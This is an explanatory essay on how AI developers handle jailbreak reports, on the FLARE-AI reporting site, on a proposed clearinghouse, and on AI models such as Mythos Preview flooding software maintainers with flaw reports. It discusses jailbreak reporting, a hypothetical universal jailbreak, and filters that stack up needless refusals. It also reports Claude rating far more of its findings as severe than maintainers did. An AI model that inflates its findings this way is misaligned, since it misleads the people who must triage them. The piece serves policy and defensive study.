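Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports of flaws whose main effect is a bad answer. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is imprecise because it comes from just 11 policies. The more important finding may be that about 250 companies don't say whether they accept jailbreak reports.

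A company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has done with prompt injection. But a finder can't know that in advance, and may not bother to write a report that the company might ignore. The study covers policies only up to August 2025, so it doesn't include the channel for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 suspension. It also leaves out most small firms that build products on other companies' models, and Piao and colleagues suspect that those firms have done even less.

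### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Google runs a bounty for flaws in its AI products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in this bounty and directs reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Piao and colleagues quote two reasons for this from Google's policy, that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

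Google's first reason is a sensible test for ordinary security flaws. Someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them hasn't harmed another customer. But if the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the harm happens outside the session.

The second reason is better, because a bounty that paid for every jailbreak could be very expensive without making the model much safer. But a developer can often block known techniques quickly, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue and the rapid response experiments suggest. An incomplete fix may justify a smaller reward, but it doesn't justify refusing reports, which Google could accept without paying for them.

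Google does let users report bad answers inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google did not acknowledge the report or give them a way to track it. They could also fill in a form explaining why an answer was illegal in their country, though Google warns that it may take no action. Neither route has a place to describe a method, so Google might learn of one harmful answer without learning of the technique that could produce thousands more. Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

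### Proposals for a shared process

The idea of a common process for AI flaws goes back to two papers from 2024. One asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. The other proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which would extend software's reporting process to safety problems and send disputes to an independent panel. The organisers of the OLMo contest at DEF CON tested a version of that process the same year.

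Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues combined these ideas in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted researchers to file standardised reports, developers to run disclosure programmes that legally protect participants, and a coordinator to pass on reports of flaws that affect several companies. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls this coordinator the Disclosure Coordination Center. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's software bounty, welcomed the proposed centre and compared it to the coordination that software vendors already rely on.

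In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI published advice for developers who want to take reports of bypassed safeguards, under the title *From bugs to bypasses*. It draws partly on UK AISI's work as a judge in the Gray Swan contest, according to Professional Security, and covers both paid programmes and unpaid ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations:

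- Define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as a success.
- Look for weaknesses internally, and deal with those, before inviting outsiders.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique number.

The two agencies warned that handling reports can be expensive and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They also left hard questions open, including how to rate a bypass without knowing where people use the model, and how to handle an attack that works on several developers' models. On the second question, *Policy Pulse* described universal jailbreaks in May 2026 as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

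### Twelve forms that don't fit together

Longpre and many of the same people then built FLARE-AI, a free website for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, and several public databases of AI incidents. They also consulted 49 people at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They describe five problems.

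Researchers often didn't know the reporting systems existed, or which one applied to their flaw. OpenAI, for example, has separate forms for security flaws and objectionable content, and some flaws could go to either.

The systems also differ on what a finder may report and how to classify it. Some accept only flaws, and others accept only incidents that have already caused harm.

Reporting systems collect very different amounts of information. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, and one run by MITRE has 53. Yet most systems have no specific fields for details that developers need, such as the version of the model. These details matter because Claude, for instance, behaves differently depending on its mode and on whether someone uses it through Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

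Eight of the 12 reporting systems have some process for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or plans to, although recipients said they need this information to decide which reports are urgent.

The fifth problem concerns child sexual abuse material, which is often illegal even to possess or send as evidence. Only one of the 12 systems gave finders guidance about it.

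### How a FLARE-AI report works

A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which fields appear later.

A report can contain up to about 30 pieces of information, but only six fields are compulsory: the reporter, the affected system, the kind of flaw, a description, the flaw's effects and the date. Contact details are optional. Other organisations' software can read the resulting file and convert it to their own format. The finder can download the file without leaving a copy on the site, or choose organisations to receive it.

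Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that succeeds in 60% of attempts on developer A's model, 25% on B's and 8% on C's. When she reports it on FLARE-AI, she says that it has caused no known harm but that someone could misuse it, so the site treats it as a vulnerability rather than an incident. She selects the three models, describes the technique and its likely effects, and rates the severity separately for individuals and for society. She also says she plans to publish within 30 days.

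On the last page, the site suggests recipients based on her answers, possibly including the three developers, CERT/CC and some incident databases. She should check the list carefully, because several of the databases publish what they receive and her description contains a working technique.

In the complete system, she would press a button and everyone would receive the report. But the version that opened on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). She would download the file and send it to everyone else herself. That still saves work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations through their own forms could take a day or more.

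CERT/CC is the most important connection, because it can act on reports as well as receive them. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how reports enter VINCE, a platform that the government's new clearinghouse also uses. Staff at CERT/CC and the university's AI incident team review each report and, if they think it warrants action, contact the affected developers. They can also contact companies that have built products on those models, and may give the flaw a CVE number or publish a note about it. A CVE number is less useful for a hosted model than for sudo, because customers have no patch to install. But it would let a company that uses models from both A and B see that both have the same flaw.

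The US cybersecurity agency CISA launched its own reporting platform, VINCE-NT, in September 2026. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders who expect CISA to act should use that platform after 17 November.

Even if all three developers receive the report, they may handle it very differently. A might block the technique within a week. B might reply that jailbreaks are out of scope. An engineer at C might try the prompt five times. At a success rate of 8%, the chance of seeing no success at all is

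$$0.92^5 \approx 0.66,$$

so C would more likely than not conclude that the jailbreak doesn't work. The researcher could prevent this mistake by stating how many attempts she made and how many succeeded, but FLARE-AI treats such statistics as optional. For jailbreaks they should probably be compulsory.

The publication date is also unresolved. The researcher has entered one, but none of the developers has agreed to it. If she publishes as soon as A has a fix, she exposes B and C, but if she waits for all three, the date depends on the slowest developer. CERT/CC could negotiate a common date if it takes the case, whereas FLARE-AI can only pass on the date she intends.

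There is little evidence so far of how well the site works. Security researchers tested early versions by filing reports about real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the designers then fixed. These tests show that people can complete the form, but not whether developers act on the reports. Zhu and colleagues gave no usage figures at launch. The most useful figures would be how many reports each developer accepted and how long the fixes took. Comparing those times with the fix times for reports sent directly to developers would show whether the site is faster.

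### What a clearinghouse would add

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called FLARE-AI a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. Their clearinghouse would have four jobs:

1. It would take reports all year, after checking who the finders are.
2. It would grade each jailbreak by one standard, with help from specialists who can tell whether an answer about, say, a pathogen is correct.
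3. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo for the fix.
4. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty, and release statistics on jailbreaks and each developer's repair times.

This would solve several problems in the example. The clearinghouse would test the jailbreak on all three models, so C couldn't dismiss it after five failed attempts. A common embargo would give the researcher a date she could rely on. B would find it harder to call the report irrelevant if its competitors had accepted it. The published statistics would put some pressure on slow developers, though less than Project Zero's threat to publish the flaw itself.

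Developers would pay the bounties, which would create a conflict of interest. If they could withdraw their money whenever they disliked a grade, the clearinghouse would have a reason to be lenient. A fixed contribution for several years would reduce that problem. Developers also have to agree to take part, and those that reject jailbreak reports today have shown the least interest in doing so.

Identity checks would keep some malicious people from using the clearinghouse to learn how graders judge weapons answers, but would also deter finders who fear a lawsuit or live under a hostile government. FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports for this reason. A compromise would be to accept anonymous reports but require finders to identify themselves before they are paid or receive anything sensitive in return.

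The clearinghouse would also have to work alongside existing bounty programmes, whose non-disclosure agreements could keep the researcher from using it. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks avoids this problem by explicitly allowing finders to tell other affected developers.

### The legal position of people who test models

Someone who reports a jailbreak usually admits to breaking the developer's terms of use, because those terms forbid attempts to get harmful answers. The most likely penalty is a closed account. Prosecution is much less likely, but the law doesn't give researchers clear protection.

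The main American computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also applies to testing for security flaws, and it is uncertain whether a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain a nerve agent counts as one.

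American copyright law separately forbids bypassing technical locks on software. The Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions, including one for security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and harmful output. The Librarian refused in October 2024, largely because the researchers' difficulties seemed to come from developers' terms of use and account bans rather than from copyright law. The security research exemption has to be renewed, and *Policy Pulse* listed 28 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on four renewal petitions.

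That refusal implies that developers could solve much of the problem themselves by changing their terms. According to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mention AI contain some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Overall, only about a fifth of the 264 companies offer one. Even fewer may protect jailbreak testing, because a safe harbour normally covers only testing that is within scope. A company that excludes jailbreaks from its programme may therefore withhold legal protection as well as money, perhaps unintentionally.

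HackerOne has drafted a standard safe harbour for AI research, in which a company authorises good-faith tests of its AI systems even where its usual terms would forbid them. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can't authorise tests of anyone else's model, so the researcher in the example would need separate protection from A, B and C. In HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026), Ilona Cohen, its chief legal officer, called robust protections for good-faith researchers essential. HackerOne sells the programmes that would include these protections, but independent researchers had asked for them two years earlier.

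Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no specific defence for security research. In September 2026 the House of Lords was considering an amendment that would require the government to review whether to add one, *Policy Pulse* reported. Even after a review, several more steps would be needed before researchers had any protection.

The law could also require developers to report jailbreaks. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines don't apply to researchers who find flaws.

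This duty probably doesn't reach most jailbreaks. The act covers products with digital elements, such as devices and installed software, and includes online services mainly when such a product depends on them. It also defines active exploitation as an attack on a system without its owner's permission, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually a customer using a service the developer has opened to them. A prompt injection flaw in an assistant installed on a phone fits the act much better, because the attacker turns somebody else's software against its owner. Regulators or courts could interpret the act more broadly, but a developer could reasonably defend leaving ordinary jailbreaks out of its reports.

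### Too many reports, legal records and leaks

A common channel makes reporting easier, so it will also bring in more bad reports. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's designers that people might flood the system with near-copies of the same prompt, and suggested using software to detect duplicates by meaning instead of exact wording.

The total workload depends on whether anyone checks reports before passing them on. Suppose one report in ten is valid, every report concerns the same three developers, and checking a report takes an hour. If a website sends every report to all three developers, they spend 30 hours checking reports for each valid jailbreak. If a clearinghouse checks all ten first and forwards only the valid one, it spends ten hours and the developers spend three, for a total of 13. The saving grows with the number of developers, but a clearinghouse needs skilled staff, and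 CERT/CC may already be short of them.

Developers may also fear that the reports they receive will count against them in a negligence suit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a sign of this fear in OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, though OpenAI later withdrew its support. A shared channel increases the risk for a developer that ignores reports, because an outside body keeps a dated copy. That may persuade developers to act on reports, but it also gives them a reason not to join. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by treating a prompt response as evidence of reasonable care.

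The most serious objection to a common channel is that it could collect dangerous techniques in one place, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge would attract attackers. FLARE-AI lowers the risk by not storing reports centrally, but each recipient still holds a copy. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report before the fix, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four recipients and 11% with twelve. The researcher in the example might therefore do better to give the full technique only to A, B, C and CERT/CC, and send the databases a summary after the fix.

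A clearinghouse would face a greater risk, since it would hold every jailbreak reported to it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared collections of attacks for training classifiers, which it would have to keep for years. It could store the harmful answers separately from the techniques, or delete the answers after grading, so that a thief wouldn't get both. But a stolen technique might still work on models that nobody had fixed.

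## When AI finds the software flaws: Project Glasswing, curl and the shortage of fixers

A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need skilled people to check the reports it receives, and software security is already short of such people. During 2026, AI models began to find software flaws faster than people could confirm and repair them. Disclosure deadlines and bug bounties date from a time when finding a flaw was the hard part, and the organisations that set their rules are now changing them.

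### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public, because attackers could have used it to find and exploit flaws. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations used it to search their own software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The project started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more on 2 June. One early find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. According to CX Today's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Targets Rising Cyber Threats From Advanced AI Models*, automated tests had hit the flawed code five million times without catching the problem.

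Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, claims that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of that total. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic bound the partners to confidentiality until May. Mozilla's results are more specific. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

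Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by 22 May the findings had thinned out at every step:

1. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
2. Six security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and 1,094 to be high or critical (62.4%).
3. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers.
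4. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530.

Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, so it is no guide to how long the other 455 will take.

By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 findings. Anthropic's public ledger listed 7,349 of them, and Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sorted those by status. The table uses his counts, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

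| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

The figure of 217 is probably too low. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that in September the ledger showed 202 fixes while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. Anthropic also says it can miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory. But even 421 was under 2% of what the company had found by then.

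VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. The duplicates don't contradict the claim, because a duplicate can still be a real flaw. The severity ratings are a bigger problem. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

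VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's work and knows of only two of those flaws being used in attacks. Garrity takes this as a sign of hype, but the aim was to fix flaws before attackers found them, so success would also produce a low number. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when customers conclude that most flaws can wait.

The slowest step is human review, in which Anthropic or a security firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and checks for an existing fix. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Some flaws wait a long time in the queue. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted ten undisclosed findings in June that were past Anthropic's 90-day window, and by September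 the ledger listed 18 flaws that were patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Google's finders and fixers

Google's AI system Big Sleep had found such flaws earlier. In late 2024 Google claimed the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software (ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*). Google later said Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in the database SQLite and thwarted efforts to exploit it (SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind’s New AI Agent Finds and Fixes Vulnerabilities*). If so, the system caught a flaw that attackers already knew about, which is more useful than finding one that nobody else would have noticed for years.

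Google introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that also writes patches, in October 2025 because it expected AI to find flaws faster than people could fix them (Popa and Flynn, 2025). It opened the agent to customers in July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, is also trying to speed up repairs by letting some paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them.

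Google also receives more reports. Its *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bounty programme now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Some of the duplicates come from the larger number of reports, but many researchers are probably also running similar tools on the same products.

### What the curl team received

curl paid bounties from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. The blog post *AI didn't kill curl's bug bounty. The bounty did* puts the total at 87 genuine flaws and more than $100,000. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, had been complaining about worthless AI-written reports, or "slop", since January 2024. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, described how they exhausted the team, and Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

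AI slop takes a long time to check because it looks like careful work. The reports were long, and some described flaws in functions that didn't exist. Stenberg described in a talk (*Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*) how much time the maintainers spent checking each invalid claim by hand. LWN recounts the remedies he tried first. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could return under a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

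The bounty made this worse by rewarding people who sent many bad reports. Suppose a report takes a minute to generate and has a 2% chance of earning $1,000. It earns its sender $20 on average, while the curl team may spend hours disproving it. Money wasn't the only problem. LWN's *Stenberg* quotes a post in which he also complains of reporters who twist whatever they find into a critical flaw and rarely help to improve curl.

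Stenberg doesn't reject AI-found bugs. When he ended the bounty, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Later in 2026, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl. The team confirmed one as a vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected the other three.

In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends maintainers who ask for it findings that no human has reviewed. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first email, which arrived on 5 November and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's system rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and also reported 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with a way to reproduce it, and many came with a suggested patch. After checking 34 of the 45, Stenberg had concluded that 19 were not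 vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Six out of 34 is far below Anthropic's 94.2% but slightly better than curl's long-run record of about eighty confirmed flaws from almost 600 reports. By that standard the scanner's accuracy is decent, though it sends months of work in one email. Stenberg thinks if curl hadn't asked for the scan, other people with AI tools would probably have found these problems and reported them separately.

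### More flaws, less time

VulnCheck had counted 100,000 new CVE numbers for 2026 by 20 November, more than double the total for 2025. At that pace, the year would end with about 113,000. Counts of serious flaws are harder to find, but Coles (2026), the marketing head of a security company, puts the number of high or critical CVEs at 2,000 to 3,000 a month in the first part of the year. Microsoft averaged about 100 fixes a month in 2025. It released more than 1,400 in October 2026, which it attributed to AI bug hunting, and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

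The institutions that process flaws have had to adjust. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards institute, no longer adds severity scores and other details to every CVE. It added them to 42,000 CVEs in 2025, but now prioritizes flaws that attackers are using and flaws in important software. Oracle replaced its quarterly patches with monthly ones.

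Attacks haven't grown nearly as fast as the CVE count. VulnCheck knows of attacks on 1,363 of this year's 100,000 flaws. In August a VulnCheck researcher told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year. So the increase in CVEs mostly creates more work, and administrators who can tell which 1% matter are in much less danger than the total suggests.

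But defenders may have very little time for that 1%. In the honeypot study from 2002 and 2003, attackers took an average of 16 days to first exploit a flaw disclosed together with its patch. Google's Project Zero now assumes the delay is zero, though this is not a measured figure. Google's threat researchers have found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without a human, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

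Embargoes are failing too. Hackaday reports that details of two serious flaws found by the research firm Calif, one in PHP and one in Java, leaked within about a month of each other, forcing the maintainers to rush out fixes. Rushing is risky, and experts and US officials told Reuters that hurried patches were behind a series of outages at airlines and banks. But Microsoft traced one of the largest outages to a fix that had already been running for three months.

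### Does a 90-day deadline still make sense?

Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026.

| Date of the report | Project Zero publishes | Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 November 2026 | 30 days after a fix, or on day 90 without one | 90 days |
| From 13 November 2026 | On day 90 | 90 days |
| From 1 January 2027 | On day 90 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 |
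| From 2 February 2027 | On day 60 | Same |
| From 3 January 2028 | On day 30 | Same |

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives Project Zero's reasons. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so waiting 30 days after a fix gives users a false sense of secrecy. Attackers are also now more likely to find the flaw on their own. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) likewise reports that rediscovery has become more common. OpenSSH's maintainers have seen several cases in which a second researcher found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified. In Rescorla's terms, $p_r$ has risen, which makes reporting a flaw more worthwhile and keeping it secret more dangerous.

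Vendors told Project Zero that a very short deadline would push them to fix the bugs it reported before more serious ones. Some might decide they can't meet it and stop trying, which is partly why the limit falls in stages. Researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. But volunteers may put Project Zero's reports first, as companies do. Some maintainers who heard from Anthropic asked it to slow down.

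People also disagree about whether the deadline should depend on severity. Silvanovich doesn't base it on severity because attackers can find a mild flaw as easily as a serious one. But mild flaws do less damage, so a team that can't fix everything in 30 days should start with the serious ones. Anthropic's two limits allow for this. Anthropic also exempts unreviewed findings, such as the 45 sent to curl.

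The deadline model from the early 2000s helps to show what the disagreement depends on. If fixing a flaw by day $\tau$ costs $K/\tau$ and users lose $a$ per day while the flaw is secret, the best day to patch is

$$\tau^*=\sqrt{K/a}.$$

With the earlier invented numbers, $K=3600$ and $a=1$, the best day is day 60. If AI makes secret flaws four times as dangerous, the best day becomes day 30. But if a backlog also makes quick fixes four times as hard, it returns to day 60. So easier discovery of flaws justifies a shorter deadline only if the danger has grown faster than the difficulty of fixing them quickly. Project Zero has good evidence that the danger has grown, but the experience of curl and Glasswing suggests that the difficulty has too.

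A deadline also puts less pressure on the vendor if attackers find most flaws anyway. In the model, the threat works because publication raises users' losses from $a$ to $b$ per day. If $a$ is already close to $b$, publication changes little except the vendor's reputation.

One way to escape the race is to make flaws harder to reach, including those nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic calls the hunt for individual vulnerabilities Sisyphean. In OpenSSH, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that could be reached before logging in. The maintainers' first fix left two gaps, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). After a second round of fixes, a default installation exposed about a fifth less code before login.

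### Cheap attacks on a model that one company controls

Automated search also makes attacks on AI models easier to find, as OpenAI's GPT-Red has done for prompt injection. But an AI developer can respond faster than most software projects because it controls the whole repair. Anthropic's software figures illustrate this advantage. Companies used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code.

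Like those companies, the developer of a hosted model doesn't need a volunteer to write the patch or an administrator to install it.

Automated search helps the developer less with checking a fix, because a search that produces a thousand jailbreaks also produces a thousand answers that somebody has to grade.

Refusals can also accumulate. Suppose a developer adds a separate filter for each of 100 jailbreaks, and each filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. If the errors are independent, the filters together block

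$$1-(1-0.0005)^{100}\approx 4.9\%$$

of harmless requests. Retraining a single classifier on all 100 should do better, because its mistakes would overlap. Software patches can slow a program down or break a feature, but a hundred small ones don't normally make it refuse one request in twenty. Some of these refusals would affect the people who fix software. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 jailbreak flags more harmless coding work, so fixing a jailbreak can make it slower to fix bugs, at least for programmers without special access.

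More attacks don't always make better training material either. In the earlier experiment with prompt injections from automated tools, training on the larger collection left agents easier to hijack in three of four tests, though this may not hold for jailbreaks.

Project Zero's new rule removes one obstacle to deadlines for disclosing jailbreaks. The team will still track whether a bug is fixed, but the publication date no longer depends on the fix. A finder and an AI developer could likewise agree on a date without first agreeing on what counts as a fix. They would have to limit what they publish, since a jailbreak that still works is usually a complete attack.

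### What is left for outsiders

The best tools for finding flaws belong to AI developers, who decide who may use them. Willison (2026) accepted the reason for restricting access in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but the restriction leaves most researchers with weaker models. Resilient Cyber warns that this unequal access will also let well-funded teams pull ahead. An outsider who tries to compete on the number of reports will mostly submit duplicates.

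Outsiders can still check developers' claims about software flaws without having a better model. Garrity used only Anthropic's public ledger to find the conflicting counts of fixes, and the curl team used its knowledge of curl to narrow five Mythos findings to one. Nobody can do the same for jailbreaks, because no AI developer publishes a comparable ledger of the reports it receives and what happened to them.

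Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the flaw is fixed. This will let researchers learn from each other's methods, which the non-disclosure agreements of the jailbreak bounties prevent.

Unusual methods remain valuable because automated tools tend to repeat the same approaches. Calif's Java flaw appears only on certain recent processors, and only after the program has decoded data enough times (about 10,000 in one test) for Java to switch to a faster routine, so a routine scan could easily miss it. Calif may have used AI as well, but somebody outside Oracle thought of looking there. For jailbreaks, one person's new idea may likewise be more useful than another thousand variations on a known trick.

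In software, outsiders can also help with the repairs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which the security firm's engineers worked with open-source maintainers. In the first week, the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. Outsiders can't submit a patch for Claude's classifiers, so with a hosted model they can only suggest a fix and, if the developer allows it, test the fix by attacking it.
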